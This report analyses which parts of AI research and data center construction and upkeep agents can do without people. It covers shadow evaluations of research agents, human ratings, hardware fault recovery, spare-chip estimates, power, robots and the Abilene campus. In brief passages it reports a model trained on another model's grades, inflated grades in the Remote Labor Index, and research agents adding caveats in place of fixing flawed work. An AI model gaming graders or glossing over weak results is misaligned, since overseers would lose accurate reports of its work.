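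Agents do well at running such comparisons because each version produces two numbers that a program can read. Someone still has to decide which designs to compare, whether results from a short test will hold in the full run, and how much error to accept for more speed. A poor choice might waste an entire training run, and no automatic score would reveal the mistake beforehand.

This team gave deployment high ratings, while OpenAI's agents did poorly at writing serving code. The two results are compatible because putting a small model into service with existing software is much easier than writing new code for a system with a huge number of users. A broad label such as "deployment" can cover tasks of very different difficulty, so there is good reason to divide the work as finely as Epoch AI does.

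### Agents on open-ended research projects

Most tests of automated research give an agent a number to improve, but researchers often start with a question and have to work out what would count as an answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this kind of work with a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, then asked the researchers who wrote that paper to grade the result as they would a submission to a leading AI conference. Because the paper wasn't public, the agent couldn't find the answer online, and the graders had already spent months on the same question.

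They did this for two papers submitted to NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. One is about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other is about detecting when data in a table has changed so much that a model's predictions may no longer be reliable. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, separate credits for AI chips, its own virtual machine and web access. The authors helped formulate the questions but gave no hints about promising approaches.

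The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, got outside reviews by web and email, and put together complete papers. When four rented machines kept crashing, one agent traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. This surprised Kirgis and colleagues' collaborators. Before they knew the results, nine of the eleven who answered had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

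The agents still needed people to supply credentials, set up the repository for their files, and fix a bug in OpenClaw, the software they ran on. People also extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable version of the papers. None of this help contributed research ideas, but even an agent that is good at research can't use a service without credentials. The bug was the only technical obstacle the agents didn't overcome themselves.

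Both papers were clear rejections. On a scale from 1 to 6, the researchers gave the personas paper a 2 and the other paper a 1. They found that the agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to the researchers' own early ones, but had tested them on small or artificial datasets and given up too soon. In the project on changed data, for example, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model and, when those failed, concluded that no such signal would work.

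A lack of time, money or feedback doesn't explain these failures. The agent on the personas project had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five, and both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. Their AI reviewer never recommended accepting a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the problems the human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, when they needed to go back and try a different approach.

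Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in different software and saw nearly all the same failures. Still, two research questions are a very small sample, and the graders had their own preferred methods and knew that an AI had written the papers. Stronger models have come out since, but Hong found similar weaknesses in November when testing some of them, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on Epoch AI's own research tasks. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

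How much agents' poor research judgment slows AI development depends on how much of that development is open-ended. Kirgis and colleagues point out that nobody knows what share of frontier progress comes from new questions and what share from steadily improving results on a known measure. If most of it comes from steady improvement, agents with poor judgment could still do most of the work, as the agent that improved a search platform's ranking system did. If new questions matter more, people will remain a bottleneck for longer, even at a company where agents write all the code.

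### Research that needs people as its subjects

Some research needs human participants because their answers or behavior are the data. An agent may be able to design the study and analyze the results, but it can't replace the participants without changing what the study measures.

Paid human ratings are the most common case. In post-training, developers often have people compare two answers to the same prompt, then train the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. Companies also hire doctors, programmers and other specialists to write examples and difficult test questions. People can do nearly all of this work at home, so it doesn't require physical presence, and the raters aren't approving anything. An agent with an account and a budget could order the ratings online, wait a few days for them and carry on.

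AI systems can replace some of these ratings. A developer doesn't need human opinions on whether a program runs faster or a proof is correct, and for many other questions a model can predict fairly well what a person would prefer. But someone has to check those predictions against real people's judgments now and then, especially when the model being trained is learning to get high grades from another model. The inflated grades in the Remote Labor Index were discovered only because human evaluators had judged the same work. A company could use far fewer human ratings, but using none would be risky.

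Trials with participants take longer. To find out whether a chatbot changes people's political views or helps programmers work faster, researchers have to recruit people, give only some of them the chatbot, and compare the groups. Many such trials can run online. Simulated participants are quicker and cheaper, but their responses are a model's predictions of how people behave, which the trial is meant to test. Universities generally require an ethics board to approve research on people, so these trials can also involve human sign-off.

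Laboratory tests of biological risk are the clearest example of AI research that needs physical presence. Developers worry that a model could help an untrained person produce a dangerous virus or bacterium. They can test the model's knowledge with written questions on a computer. But a good written answer doesn't show that a beginner could follow it in a laboratory, where success also depends on handling small volumes of liquid, keeping samples clean and noticing when something has gone wrong. To test that, researchers bring beginners into a supervised laboratory and give them harmless tasks that require similar skills. Some are allowed to use the model, and others only ordinary sources such as web search.

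A laboratory robot could do much of a technician's work in such a study, but it could not replace the beginners, because the study measures what an untrained person can do with the model's help. Cells also take days to grow, and faster computers would not shorten that time.

These laboratory trials matter most for deciding whether a model is safe to release. They produce little that a company needs to train the next model. A developer that skipped them could keep improving its systems and using them internally, though it would know less about the dangers. Unlike a broken machine, a missing trial stops AI development only if a law, a contract or the company's own policy requires the trial before the next step.

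### What is left for people

Agents don't yet do some research tasks alone. The reasons differ, and each would take a different change to remove.

| What people still do | Main reason | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Repair and replace research hardware | Physical | Robots, or enough spare machines to postpone repairs |
| Take part in laboratory trials | Physical | Nothing, unless developers accept weaker evidence |
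| Choose research questions and recognize dead ends | Judgment | More capable models |
| Correct long or difficult coding tasks | Judgment and skill | More capable models |
| Approve large runs and releases | Permission | A change in company rules, and in some cases laws or contracts |
| Supply accounts and credentials | Permission | An account holder who gives agents broader access |

Most of what people still do in the research itself is exercise judgment, and agents' progress in judgment is also the hardest to forecast. Agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, but we can't infer from that how quickly they will learn to recognize a bad research direction. Researchers can train agents on thousands of automatically scored coding tasks, whereas finding out whether a research direction was good may take months and an expert's opinion.

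Because a missing permission can keep a task at level 4, Anthropic's index could rise without any improvement in Claude if staff stopped requiring approval for work they had always approved. The index could also stay at level 4 for years if the company kept people in charge of tasks that Claude can do well. To find out whether permission or ability is the limit, a company would have to record how often its reviewers change or reject an agent's work. If they almost never do, permission is probably the main limit, though the reviewers may also be missing mistakes.

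Apart from trials with people, few research tasks are physical. Writing code, running experiments, analyzing results and monitoring training runs are all done on a computer, and OpenAI's agents already succeed at the monitoring about four times in five. The main physical task on Epoch AI's list is keeping the hardware working, which every experiment that agents run depends on.

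## Keeping a data center running

Faults interrupt a large training run several times a day. Software now handles most of the immediate response, such as finding the faulty machine, switching to a spare and restarting the job. People repair the machine afterwards. How long a data center could run without people depends partly on how many spares it has, but more on its power and cooling, where one unrepaired fault can stop every machine in the building.

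### From alarm to repaired server

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes running a cluster of 63 servers that trained a language model with 102 billion parameters in late 2025. Lablup is a Korean company whose software manages such clusters. Each server holds eight GPUs, the most common type of AI chip. Sixty servers trained the model, and three were spares.

Suppose one GPU in a 480-GPU training run loses its connection to the rest of its server. The GPUs combine their results after every step, so the other 479 have to stop and wait. The table shows what happens from this fault to its repair.

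| Step | What happens | Who or what does it |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | The GPU's control software logs a numbered error code | Software |
| Removal from the job | The scheduler takes the server out and puts a spare in its place | Software |
| Restart | The servers load the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model, and continue from there | Software |
| Ticket | Remote checks show whether a reboot has cured the fault; if not, a repair order goes out | Mostly software |
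| Technician | Somebody brings the right part to the right rack | Person |
| Part swap | Somebody replaces the GPU, the cable or the whole server | Person, with robots in trials |
| Test | Diagnostic programs run on the server before it takes on work again | Software, after a person has reconnected everything |

Many faults don't need a technician. Lablup lists seven error codes, and the recommended response is to restart the training program for three of them, reset the GPU for another three, and reboot the server for the last. Software can normally do all of this over the network. A technician has to visit only if the fault persists or recurs.

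When a restart fails, Lablup's system tries again, typically after 11 minutes. These automatic retries got the job running again in four of 12 series, or 33 percent, while recovery by hand succeeded 12.5 percent of the time. Median downtime was 1.9 hours with automatic retries and 3.3 hours without them. The sample is small, and people may have dealt with harder faults. Even so, software can begin a restart at night without waking an engineer.

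Automatic recovery of failed training runs is fairly new. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes developers taking turns on call to restart failed runs by hand, because the training software of the time had no automatic recovery. They could do this remotely, but someone had to be available at any hour.

Software has also become good at finding the faulty machine. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool at Meta that works out which GPUs all the others are waiting for. In tests with about 1,500 deliberately caused failures that made training jobs hang, the tool identified the right server 97.8 percent of the time and otherwise gave a short list that included it. A full analysis takes less than five seconds, even with more than 32,000 GPUs.

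Faults that trigger no alarm take much longer to find. A damaged chip sometimes returns wrong numbers without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. In one of Meta's runs, this and similar numerical problems caused 37 interruptions, all from seven servers, and tracing them took people several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighboring parameters out of two trillion had suddenly jumped by more than ten million. Finding these faults requires skill but no physical presence, so better agents could take over the work. Meta has already automated part of it with a program that repeats training steps on many servers and looks for any whose results differ.

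A part can also slow down without failing. Lablup found that three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators or software kept a server out of a job. In some of those cases, they did so because training had repeatedly slowed down on the server. The cluster didn't record the speed of each training step, so operators noticed slow servers only by comparing sessions.

### Interruptions in Meta's training runs

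*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's pre-training run, on up to 16,384 GPUs, stopped 466 times over a 54-day period. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, for example to update firmware. The other 419, nearly eight a day, were unexpected, and confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78 percent of them. Even so, the run spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training and needed significant manual intervention only three times.

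Three interventions in 54 days is one every 18 days, but this figure appears to cover only the work of keeping the run going. Automation can take a broken server out of a job, but the server stays broken until somebody repairs it, and the record doesn't include a count of those repairs.

Salpekar and colleagues give newer figures for a recurring Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs. The table compares unexpected interruptions in the two records.

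| Cause | Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs | Newer job, about 32,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU, apart from its memory | 148 (35%) | 50 (7%) |
| GPU main memory | 72 (17%) | 155 (23%) |
| Software bugs | 54 (13%) | 48 (7%) |
| Network switches and cables | 35 (8%) | 36 (5%) |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 (8%) | 42 (6%) |
| Silent data corruption and numerical errors | 6 (1%) | 37 (5%) |
| Storage drives | 3 (1%) | 30 (4%) |
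| Devices on the server's internal connections | Not listed | 122 (18%) |
| Everything else | 69 (16%) | 158 (23%) |
| Total | 419 | 678 |

The Llama 3 paper gives 30.1 percent as the share for faulty GPUs, but its counts add up to 419, and the 148 listed for faulty GPUs is 35 percent of that.

If each server holds eight GPUs, unexpected interruptions fell from about 3.8 to 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day. Salpekar and colleagues attribute the drop in faulty GPUs to fixes for specific problems and quicker removal of malfunctioning GPUs. Other problems became more common, including a firmware bug that stopped some storage drives from accepting new data. So operators can't assume that a cluster's future failures will be ones they already know how to handle.

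Larger runs fail more often because they have more parts. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that if each network link lasted five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would probably have its first link failure within half an hour. Meta's production data show a failure every 18 minutes at that size, counting all causes. A full restart takes up to ten minutes, which would leave as little as about 44 percent of the time for training.

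To shorten the delay from each failure, Meta divided the GPUs into large groups that each train a complete copy of the model on different data. When a server fails, only its group stops. Once the server is repaired or replaced, the group copies the current state from the others and rejoins. This cut the delay per failure from ten minutes to three and raised useful training time to 80 percent. With a failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day, it would be impractical for a person to approve each restart, so restarts have to be automatic.

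### How long spare chips would last

Spares let software postpone repairs, and a simple formula gives a rough idea of how long. Let *s* be the share of all chips that are spares and *f* the share that fail for good each year. If failures occur at a steady rate, a share e^(−*ft*) of the chips still works after *t* years. The spares run out when the working chips are only just enough for the job, which is when e^(−*ft*) = 1 − *s*. Solving for *t* gives:

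*t* = −ln(1 − *s*) / *f*

When the fraction of spares, *s*, is small, the spares last about *s*/*f* years, where *f* is the annual failure rate. With 5 percent spares and 5 percent failures a year, they last about a year.

Three of the 63 servers in Lablup's cluster were spares, so the spare share, *s*, was 4.8 percent. *LLM360 K2* (2025), on training an open model with 480 GPUs, describes four backup servers in addition to the 60 in use, or 6.25 percent of the total. That project had hardware problems almost every week.

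The permanent failure rate is harder to find, because companies mostly report interruptions. Counting every interruption attributed to a GPU or its main memory as a different failed chip gives a rough upper limit on GPU failures. Llama 3's training run had 220 such interruptions in 54 days among 16,384 GPUs, or about 9 percent a year. The same calculation for Meta's newer job gives about 3 percent, again with eight GPUs per server.

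A single failed chip can also put seven working ones out of use, because operators like Lablup take the whole server out of service. If 3 percent of chips fail each year and each failure removes a server of eight, the cluster loses servers at a rate of about 24 percent a year. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites similar figures from IBM, whose AI clusters had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, or 24 to 60 percent a year. Many of those failures needed repair by the vendor. The next table puts these rates into the formula.

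| Loss per year (*f*) | Basis | With 4.8% spares | With 6.25% spares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Meta's newer job, chips replaced one by one | 1.6 years | 2.2 years |
| 9% | Llama 3, chips replaced one by one | 6.5 months | 8.6 months |
| 24% | Meta's newer job with whole servers removed, or IBM's lower rate | 2.4 months | 3.2 months |
| 60% | IBM's higher rate | 1 month | 1.3 months |

The results range from one month to about two years, and the true figure could lie outside that range. The estimates based on Meta's data are probably too pessimistic about the chips, since many interruptions don't leave a part that needs replacing. *Leto* (2026) cites a study of 19 large training jobs at the Chinese technology company ByteDance, where restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures. It also cites a study of 256 GPUs, where restarting the training program resolved 73 percent.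 If restarts resolved the same shares of failures at the 3 percent rate, a 4.8 percent stock of spares would last about two years using the ByteDance figure and about six using the other.

*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), another ByteDance record, reports that monitoring software detected 38,236 explicit failures in three months on 9,600 GPUs. These can't all have been dead GPUs, because ByteDance would have had to replace every chip about four times, yet the cluster spent 97 percent of its time on useful training.

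Other factors shorten the estimate. The chip figures don't include servers that drop out because of a bad network card, drive or power supply. Spare GPUs don't help if a network switch fails and nobody replaces it. The formula also assumes a constant failure rate, but parts that have run hot for years may fail faster.

Training could continue after the spares ran out if engineers or agents reconfigured the job to use fewer chips. Meta's method of letting the remaining groups carry on already does this for short periods. Even at a loss of 24 percent a year, half the servers would still work after almost three years, but only if the building kept supplying them with power and cooling.

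### Power, cooling and outside connections

The spares formula treats failures as separate events, each affecting one chip or server. A failed pump or electrical switch can affect thousands of servers at once, including the spares, which are usually in the same building.

Power problems are the most common cause of serious data center outages. In *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), 56 percent of the 85 respondents to a question about their most recent outage with a noticeable impact named power as the main cause. The survey comes from the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers and advises their operators. The exact share is uncertain because the sample is small and the figure was 45 percent the year before, but power has been the leading cause in every one of these surveys since 2020.

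Data centers have backup systems for a grid failure, but these have to work in sequence. Batteries in an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) take over at once, then generators start and a transfer switch connects the building to them. This equipment is itself a common cause of power-related outages. Operators surveyed for *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) most often named UPS failures as a top cause of such outages (39 percent), followed by transfer switches (34 percent) and generators (28 percent). Respondents could name up to three causes.

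Most operators install spare equipment. In the *Global Data Center Survey 2026*, 44 percent of respondents said they usually had two complete sets of power equipment, and 40 percent had one unit more than necessary. With one extra unit, a data center can survive the first failure, but it has no protection against a second until somebody repairs the first. Backup equipment therefore gives technicians time to arrive, but its value falls quickly if nobody comes. Generators also need diesel, and a grid failure can disrupt deliveries. A digital agent could order more fuel, but a driver would still have to bring it.

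Cooling failures leave less time to respond. Robb (2026) writes in *Data Center Outages Are Less Frequent but More Expensive, Uptime Finds* that even a brief cooling interruption can force GPU systems to slow down or shut off. Software can shut the machines down to protect them, but it can't replace a pump or stop a leak. Heat affects performance even when nothing is broken. During Llama 3 training, speed varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day because GPUs adjust their speed to the temperature and middays were hotter.

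Large training runs also put unusual strain on the power system. When tens of thousands of GPUs pause together to save a checkpoint, the building's demand can change within moments by tens of megawatts, which *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes as stretching the limits of the grid. Major data center fires have gradually become more frequent, and Donnellan and colleagues name lithium-ion batteries in UPS systems as a clear contributor, though the rise may partly reflect the growing number of facilities. Fire protection systems can also stop work if they go off by accident.

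Serious outages are fairly rare in staffed data centers. In the 2026 survey, 47 percent of operators reported that their organization had an outage with a noticeable impact in the previous three years. About a tenth of those, or roughly one in twenty of all organizations, rated their worst outage serious or severe. These are mostly conventional data centers maintained by people, so the figure can't be used to predict how long an unattended AI data center would run.

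An AI training site may have less protection against outages than a conventional data center. Some companies built large training sites quickly, using designs from cryptocurrency mining that include relatively little backup equipment. This can make economic sense because a training run can resume from a checkpoint after a power cut, while customers of a live service notice an outage immediately. Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk see signs that newer AI sites have more backup, but say nobody yet understands well how often such sites fail or why.

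People also cause outages. In the Uptime Institute's 2026 resilience survey, 92 percent of respondents said human error had contributed at least a little to a significant outage at their organization. The most common mistake was not following procedures. A data center without people would avoid some of these mistakes, such as an electrician working on the wrong circuit. But no one would test generators, replace aging batteries or clean filters, so the benefit would last only until the neglected equipment started to fail.

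A data center also depends on the cables that link it to the outside world. Damage to external fiber was the leading cause of publicly reported outages in 2025. Operators can lease a second route and let software switch to it, but a crew has to repair the broken cable, sometimes from a ship. Without an outside connection, a training run inside one building could continue, but an agent running elsewhere could no longer supervise it, and customers could no longer reach any model in the building.

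### Staff, security and who may change the settings

Someone has to be available at all hours to deal with these faults. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one position staffed around the clock takes more than four people on 40-hour weeks, before holidays and sick leave. One position is rarely enough, because electrical equipment, cooling systems and servers require different skills. A large operator can move some of the monitoring to a central control room, but repair staff need to be close to the building.

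In the 2026 survey, 53 percent of operators had difficulty finding qualified candidates, up from 46 percent in 2025. Electrical skills and junior operations roles were the most common gaps, each named by 38 percent, and 28 percent had lost staff to competitors. In its 2025 staffing survey, the Uptime Institute found that junior and mid-level operations staff had the highest turnover, at 57 percent. An AI company with plenty of money and chips can therefore still be short of staff to keep its data centers running.

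Site security is easier to partly automate. Fortune (2026) reports strong demand from AI firms for four-legged robots such as Boston Dynamics' Spot, which can patrol a large site on their own, film around the clock and alert the authorities to a threat. Someone still has to come when an alarm goes off, and people decide who enters the site.

Much of the remaining work happens on a screen, where the limit is often permission. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues asked operators which decisions they would leave to an AI system that had been trained adequately on past data. These are the shares who would allow each one:

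| Decision | Operators who would allow it |
|---|---|
| Analyzing sensor data and ranking alarms | 71% |
| Predictive maintenance | 65% |
| Controlling settings, such as cooling temperatures, within fixed limits | 31% |
| Changing the configuration of mechanical and electrical equipment | 16% |
| None | 9% |

Operators trust an AI system much less when it would control the equipment itself. They have good reason to be careful, since a wrong setting could shut down the whole building. But the respondents mostly run conventional data centers, and AI companies may already be more willing to give AI systems this control.

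### Robots in data centers

A robot that could repair servers would remove the main physical step in the sequence. Several companies are working on such robots, and Meta's trials are the best documented.

TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) describes Meta's trials of data center robots, based on what current and former workers told Wired in August. In Altoona, Iowa, two robots from Watney Robotics, each with two arms, have been practicing cable work since June 2025. They work under supervision and are slower than human technicians. Meta is also testing a Kinova robotic arm to switch servers off and on. At its Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio, ABB machines remove and reseat components, a common fix for loose connections. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* describes the Ohio machine as an arm on a wheeled platform that works like a scissor lift.

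Meta has simpler robots in regular use. One moves heavy server racks, another tracks inventory, and both work at several sites. A small device presses the power button on Mac Minis and similar computers. The technology site tbreak reports that Meta is also testing the inventory robot for inspecting failures. The robot's camera is grayscale, so it can't tell a green indicator light from a red one, and people have to do some of the checks. It also has trouble with corners and with cables on the floor. Workers complain about the time robots spend charging, and they have to move some of the machines between buildings.

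One Meta worker told Wired that a cable-swapping robot that worked well could eventually remove up to 80 percent of the workload in some roles. This is one employee's estimate and depends on a robot that doesn't exist yet, though some headlines have presented it as a forecast for data center work in general. Even if the estimate proved right, someone would still have to come in to do the rest, like the engineer who visits once a quarter.

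Cables are especially difficult for robots because they bend, overlap and hide the sockets behind them. Microsoft's robotics research project *CRAFT* works on separate parts of this problem. One robot grips transceivers, the small plug-in devices that convert electrical signals into light for fiber cables, while trying not to disturb the cables around them. When plugging in a connector, a robot uses the resistance it senses to find the socket and line up with it. For crowded racks, the team built a tool like a pair of chopsticks, which one arm uses to push the cables aside while a second arm inserts the transceiver. In one demonstration, a robot removed and replaced every connector on a network switch for Nvidia's GB200 chips.

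That demonstration shows a robot can do the delicate part of the job. Microsoft calls the success rate high but gives no number, and an operator would need to know how often the robot damages a neighboring cable over thousands of repairs. Working on one switch is also much easier than working in a full rack. Meta has acknowledged internally that its robots can't yet handle the dense cabling of Nvidia's newer GB300 systems. So the most advanced AI hardware, where an idle hour costs the most, is also among the hardest for robots to maintain.

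By September 2026, robots that carry, count and patrol were reported to be more widely deployed, while those that repair servers were still in trials. Helen Oleynikova, who runs the company Exclaim Robotics, told Wired that there had been "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution". Meta's hiring plans fit this assessment. When reporters asked about the robots, a Meta spokesman said "we need more workers, not fewer". Axios' *Meta launches $115 million data center job guarantee* (2026) reports that the company offers free training in trades such as fiber installation, plumbing and electrical work, and promises every graduate a job. Much of that work will be in construction, so the program is only indirect evidence about repairs.

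## Building new computing capacity

An AI company that wants more compute needs new chips and a building with enough power and cooling to run them. Building this capacity takes far more physical work than operating a finished data center, and many of the people who must approve it work outside the company. The table gives rough times for each step in large US projects in 2025 and 2026. The steps overlap, so adding the times would overstate the total.

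| Step | Typical time | Who works on site | Whose approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making and packaging chips | About three months or more in the plant, after a much longer wait for memory and production slots | Equipment technicians, process engineers | The manufacturer; an export licensing office for some destinations |
| Buying a site | Months | Surveyors, soil engineers | The landowner; often a planning board |
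| Securing power | Four years on average in the main markets, up to seven | Line workers, substation electricians | The utility and the grid operator |
| Getting permits | Months to more than a year | Inspectors | The planning board, environmental regulator and building department |
| Putting up buildings and cooling | One to two years for the first building | Concrete crews, ironworkers, electricians, pipefitters | Building and fire inspectors |
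| Installing and testing equipment | About five months after the roof is finished | Network technicians, test engineers | Inspectors; the customer who takes over the building |

### Why so few plants make AI chips

Nvidia designs most AI chips but doesn't manufacture them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes them, along with the chips that Google, Amazon and AMD design. Most of TSMC's advanced plants are in Taiwan. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only commercial supplier of the lithography machines that print the finest patterns. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply nearly all the high-speed memory that sits next to the processor.

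This concentration exists partly because an advanced plant costs tens of billions of dollars. Manufacturers also learn to reduce defects largely by making enormous numbers of chips, so the company with the most customers gets the most practice. Customers can't switch easily either, because engineers design each chip for one manufacturer's process, and moving it means redesigning much of it. TSMC itself took more than three years to go from starting construction in Arizona in 2021 to volume production in late 2024. It blamed part of the delay on a shortage of workers who could install the equipment, and sent experienced technicians from Taiwan.

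A finished wafer, the silicon disc that holds many chips, then goes to a packaging plant, where machines mount processors and memory on a shared base. The International Energy Agency (IEA)'s *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists memory and advanced packaging among the bottlenecks for new data centers. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter summary of the agency's findings, gives a lead time of one to two years for high-end memory.

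Chip plants are among the most automated factories in the world. Overhead vehicles carry sealed boxes of wafers between machines, and software decides which batch goes where. A wafer can go through more than a thousand steps with hardly anyone touching it, which also improves quality because people shed dust. But technicians still clean and repair the machines, and ASML keeps its own service engineers at customers' plants. TSMC employs more than 80,000 people. A plant might run for a while with almost nobody on the floor, but without maintenance its machines would gradually go out of service, as they would in a data center.

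Exporting some chips also requires government approval. The US Commerce Department requires export licenses for advanced AI chips going to China and a number of other countries, but not for chips installed in the US. Its decision depends on the chip, the destination and the buyer. US regulations set a 90-day limit for resolving an application, not counting several kinds of delay. In November 2025 the department authorized sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or the equivalent, to each of two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia.

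Export controls limit Chinese developers' access to TSMC's chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, which uses Huawei's own Ascend chips, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This suggests that replacing the leading suppliers is hard even for a large company, though comparing two sites can't show how much of the gap is due to export controls.

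### Waiting for electricity

Connecting a data center to the grid often takes longer than building it. Spencer Ogden's *Why Are Data Centers Waiting Years for a Grid Connection?* cites a 2026 outlook by the property firm JLL, in which the average wait exceeds four years in the main US markets and reaches seven in Northern Virginia. In most of the country, a modern data center takes 18 to 24 months from groundbreaking to final testing.

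Before agreeing to connect a new customer, a utility has to study whether its lines and power plants can serve that customer without causing trouble elsewhere. Crews then build whatever is missing. The equipment is scarce, and *The IEA Weighs in* gives lead times of two to three years for transformers and five for gas turbines. *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US power projects that came online in 2025 took a median of five years to go from requesting a grid connection to operating commercially. An executive at the insurance firm Marsh told Osmonbekov that 50 to 60 percent of data center projects will probably miss the one-to-two-year schedule that companies hope for.

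Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center* reports that in April 2026 large customers had asked to connect about 410 gigawatts to the main Texas grid, hundreds of times the size of a very large campus. Many of these requests are probably speculative, since a developer can apply in several places for a single project, but they still add to the long queues because the utility has to sort the serious ones from the rest.

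No single authority can clear the queue, because the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees the rules of regional grid operators, while utilities and state commissions decide how customers pay for new lines. In June 2026 FERC ordered six grid operators to show within 60 days that their rules met five criteria, including faster studies of large new customers. Majkut, Garcia and Gilchrist, in *Large Load Reform*, checked each operator's existing rules against each criterion and judged them plausibly sufficient in only 6 of 30 cases. They expect reform to take several years. In November PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, proposed studying large customers and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). This could remove years of waiting for a decision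 but wouldn't speed up transformer deliveries.

Some developers avoid the queue by generating their own electricity. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found that at least three of the seven US sites in Stargate, the data center program of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, will use on-site gas plants. These developers then depend on turbine suppliers and on the environmental regulator that issues the air permit. Under the Clean Air Act, regulators have up to a year to decide on a complete application for a major new source of pollution. *The IEA Weighs in* reports that developers have proposed 70 gigawatts of on-site power but are building only 5.6.

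A data center can also connect to the grid sooner by agreeing to let the utility cut its power when the grid is under strain. Training runs can tolerate such cuts better than live services can.

### From bare land to a full campus in Abilene

Stargate's first campus, in Abilene, Texas, is unusually well documented. Crusoe, a data center developer, built it, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. The sequence below draws on Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene*, which covers the power plant, and several workforce counts. Server power excludes cooling and other overhead.

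| Date | What happened | Server power running |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Crews start clearing land for the first two buildings | 0 |
| December 2024 | The shell of the first building is complete; Crusoe orders ten gas turbines | 0 |
| January 2025 | Crusoe applies for an air permit for the gas plant | 0 |
| March 2025 | Crusoe announces six more buildings; about 2,000 people work on site daily | 0 |
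| June 2025 | Oracle starts delivering racks of Nvidia chips | 0 |
| August 2025 | More than 5,600 construction workers come in daily | 0 |
| September 2025 | Building 1 goes into operation | 103 MW |
| December 2025 | Building 2 follows | 206 MW |
| January 2026 | Crews finish 360 MW of gas generation after 13 months | 206 MW |
| May 2026 | Buildings 3 and 4 follow | 412 MW |
| September 2026 | Oracle says six of the eight buildings have gone to the customer | 618 MW |
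| November 2026 | Buildings 7 and 8 follow | 824 MW |

Epoch AI estimated most of the operating dates from satellite images, permits and company statements, and these estimates could be off by a month or more. By these dates, the first building took about 16 months and the whole campus 29. Crusoe (2025) had expected to power up the first two buildings in the first half of 2025 and complete the other six in mid-2026, so both phases seem to have run several months late.

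The 29 months also exclude much of the wait for power. The site already had a 200-megawatt substation, built in 2022 and expanded in 2024, which was enough for the first two buildings. Another company, Lancium, handled the land and a 1.2-gigawatt grid connection. A developer starting with an empty site and no grid connection would have needed longer. Crusoe also saved time by overlapping steps, such as ordering turbines before it applied for the air permit.

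The first racks arrived about three months before Building 1 began operating. Across many sites, Epoch AI assumes 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, which covers interior work, racks and the network. It allows longer if power or cooling isn't ready. During this period, test engineers flush the cooling pipes, run large electric heaters in place of servers, and cut the power to see whether the backup system takes over. Software can run the test sequence and read the sensors, but somebody has to connect the heaters and fix any leaks.

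w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas* reports that in late 2025 Crusoe thanked the 7,000 electricians, construction professionals and other tradespeople who came to Abilene every day. Construction Owners' *Stargate AI data center nears completion in Abilene* reports roughly 6,000 workers during later construction, with about 300 permanent jobs expected once the campus is running. If the site averaged 4,000 workers over 29 months of construction, building it took nearly 10,000 worker-years, more than the 300 permanent staff would work in 30 years.

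*Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center* (Obando, 2026) reports a smaller number, around 700 union tradespeople, for another OpenAI and Oracle campus. That number covers people working under one labor agreement and may not include everyone on site at the busiest time.

### What software could take over

A digital agent could do much of the work that comes before construction. It could search maps for large plots near power lines, gas pipelines and fiber cables, and rank them by cost. It could draft electrical plans, simulate airflow and cooling, fill in permit applications and answer a regulator's written questions. During construction it could order parts, compare deliveries with the schedule and reassign crews to another building when a shipment is late.

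In KPMG's April 2026 survey, *Future of Power*, 59 percent of electric utilities and 55 percent of data center developers expected AI to have a major impact on grid problems caused by large new customers. Respondents most often named forecasting demand, predicting maintenance needs and detecting faults as uses, all of which an agent could do on a computer. These expectations are weak evidence of how much time the tools save in practice.

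Each of these tasks leads to another that the agent can't finish alone. Someone has to drill into the ground to check that it can carry the building. US building departments generally require a licensed engineer or architect to seal the plans for a large project, and that person is professionally responsible for them. At a public hearing, a planning board expects to question somebody who can make commitments for the developer. After that, most of the work is pouring concrete, lifting steel, pulling cable and welding pipes.

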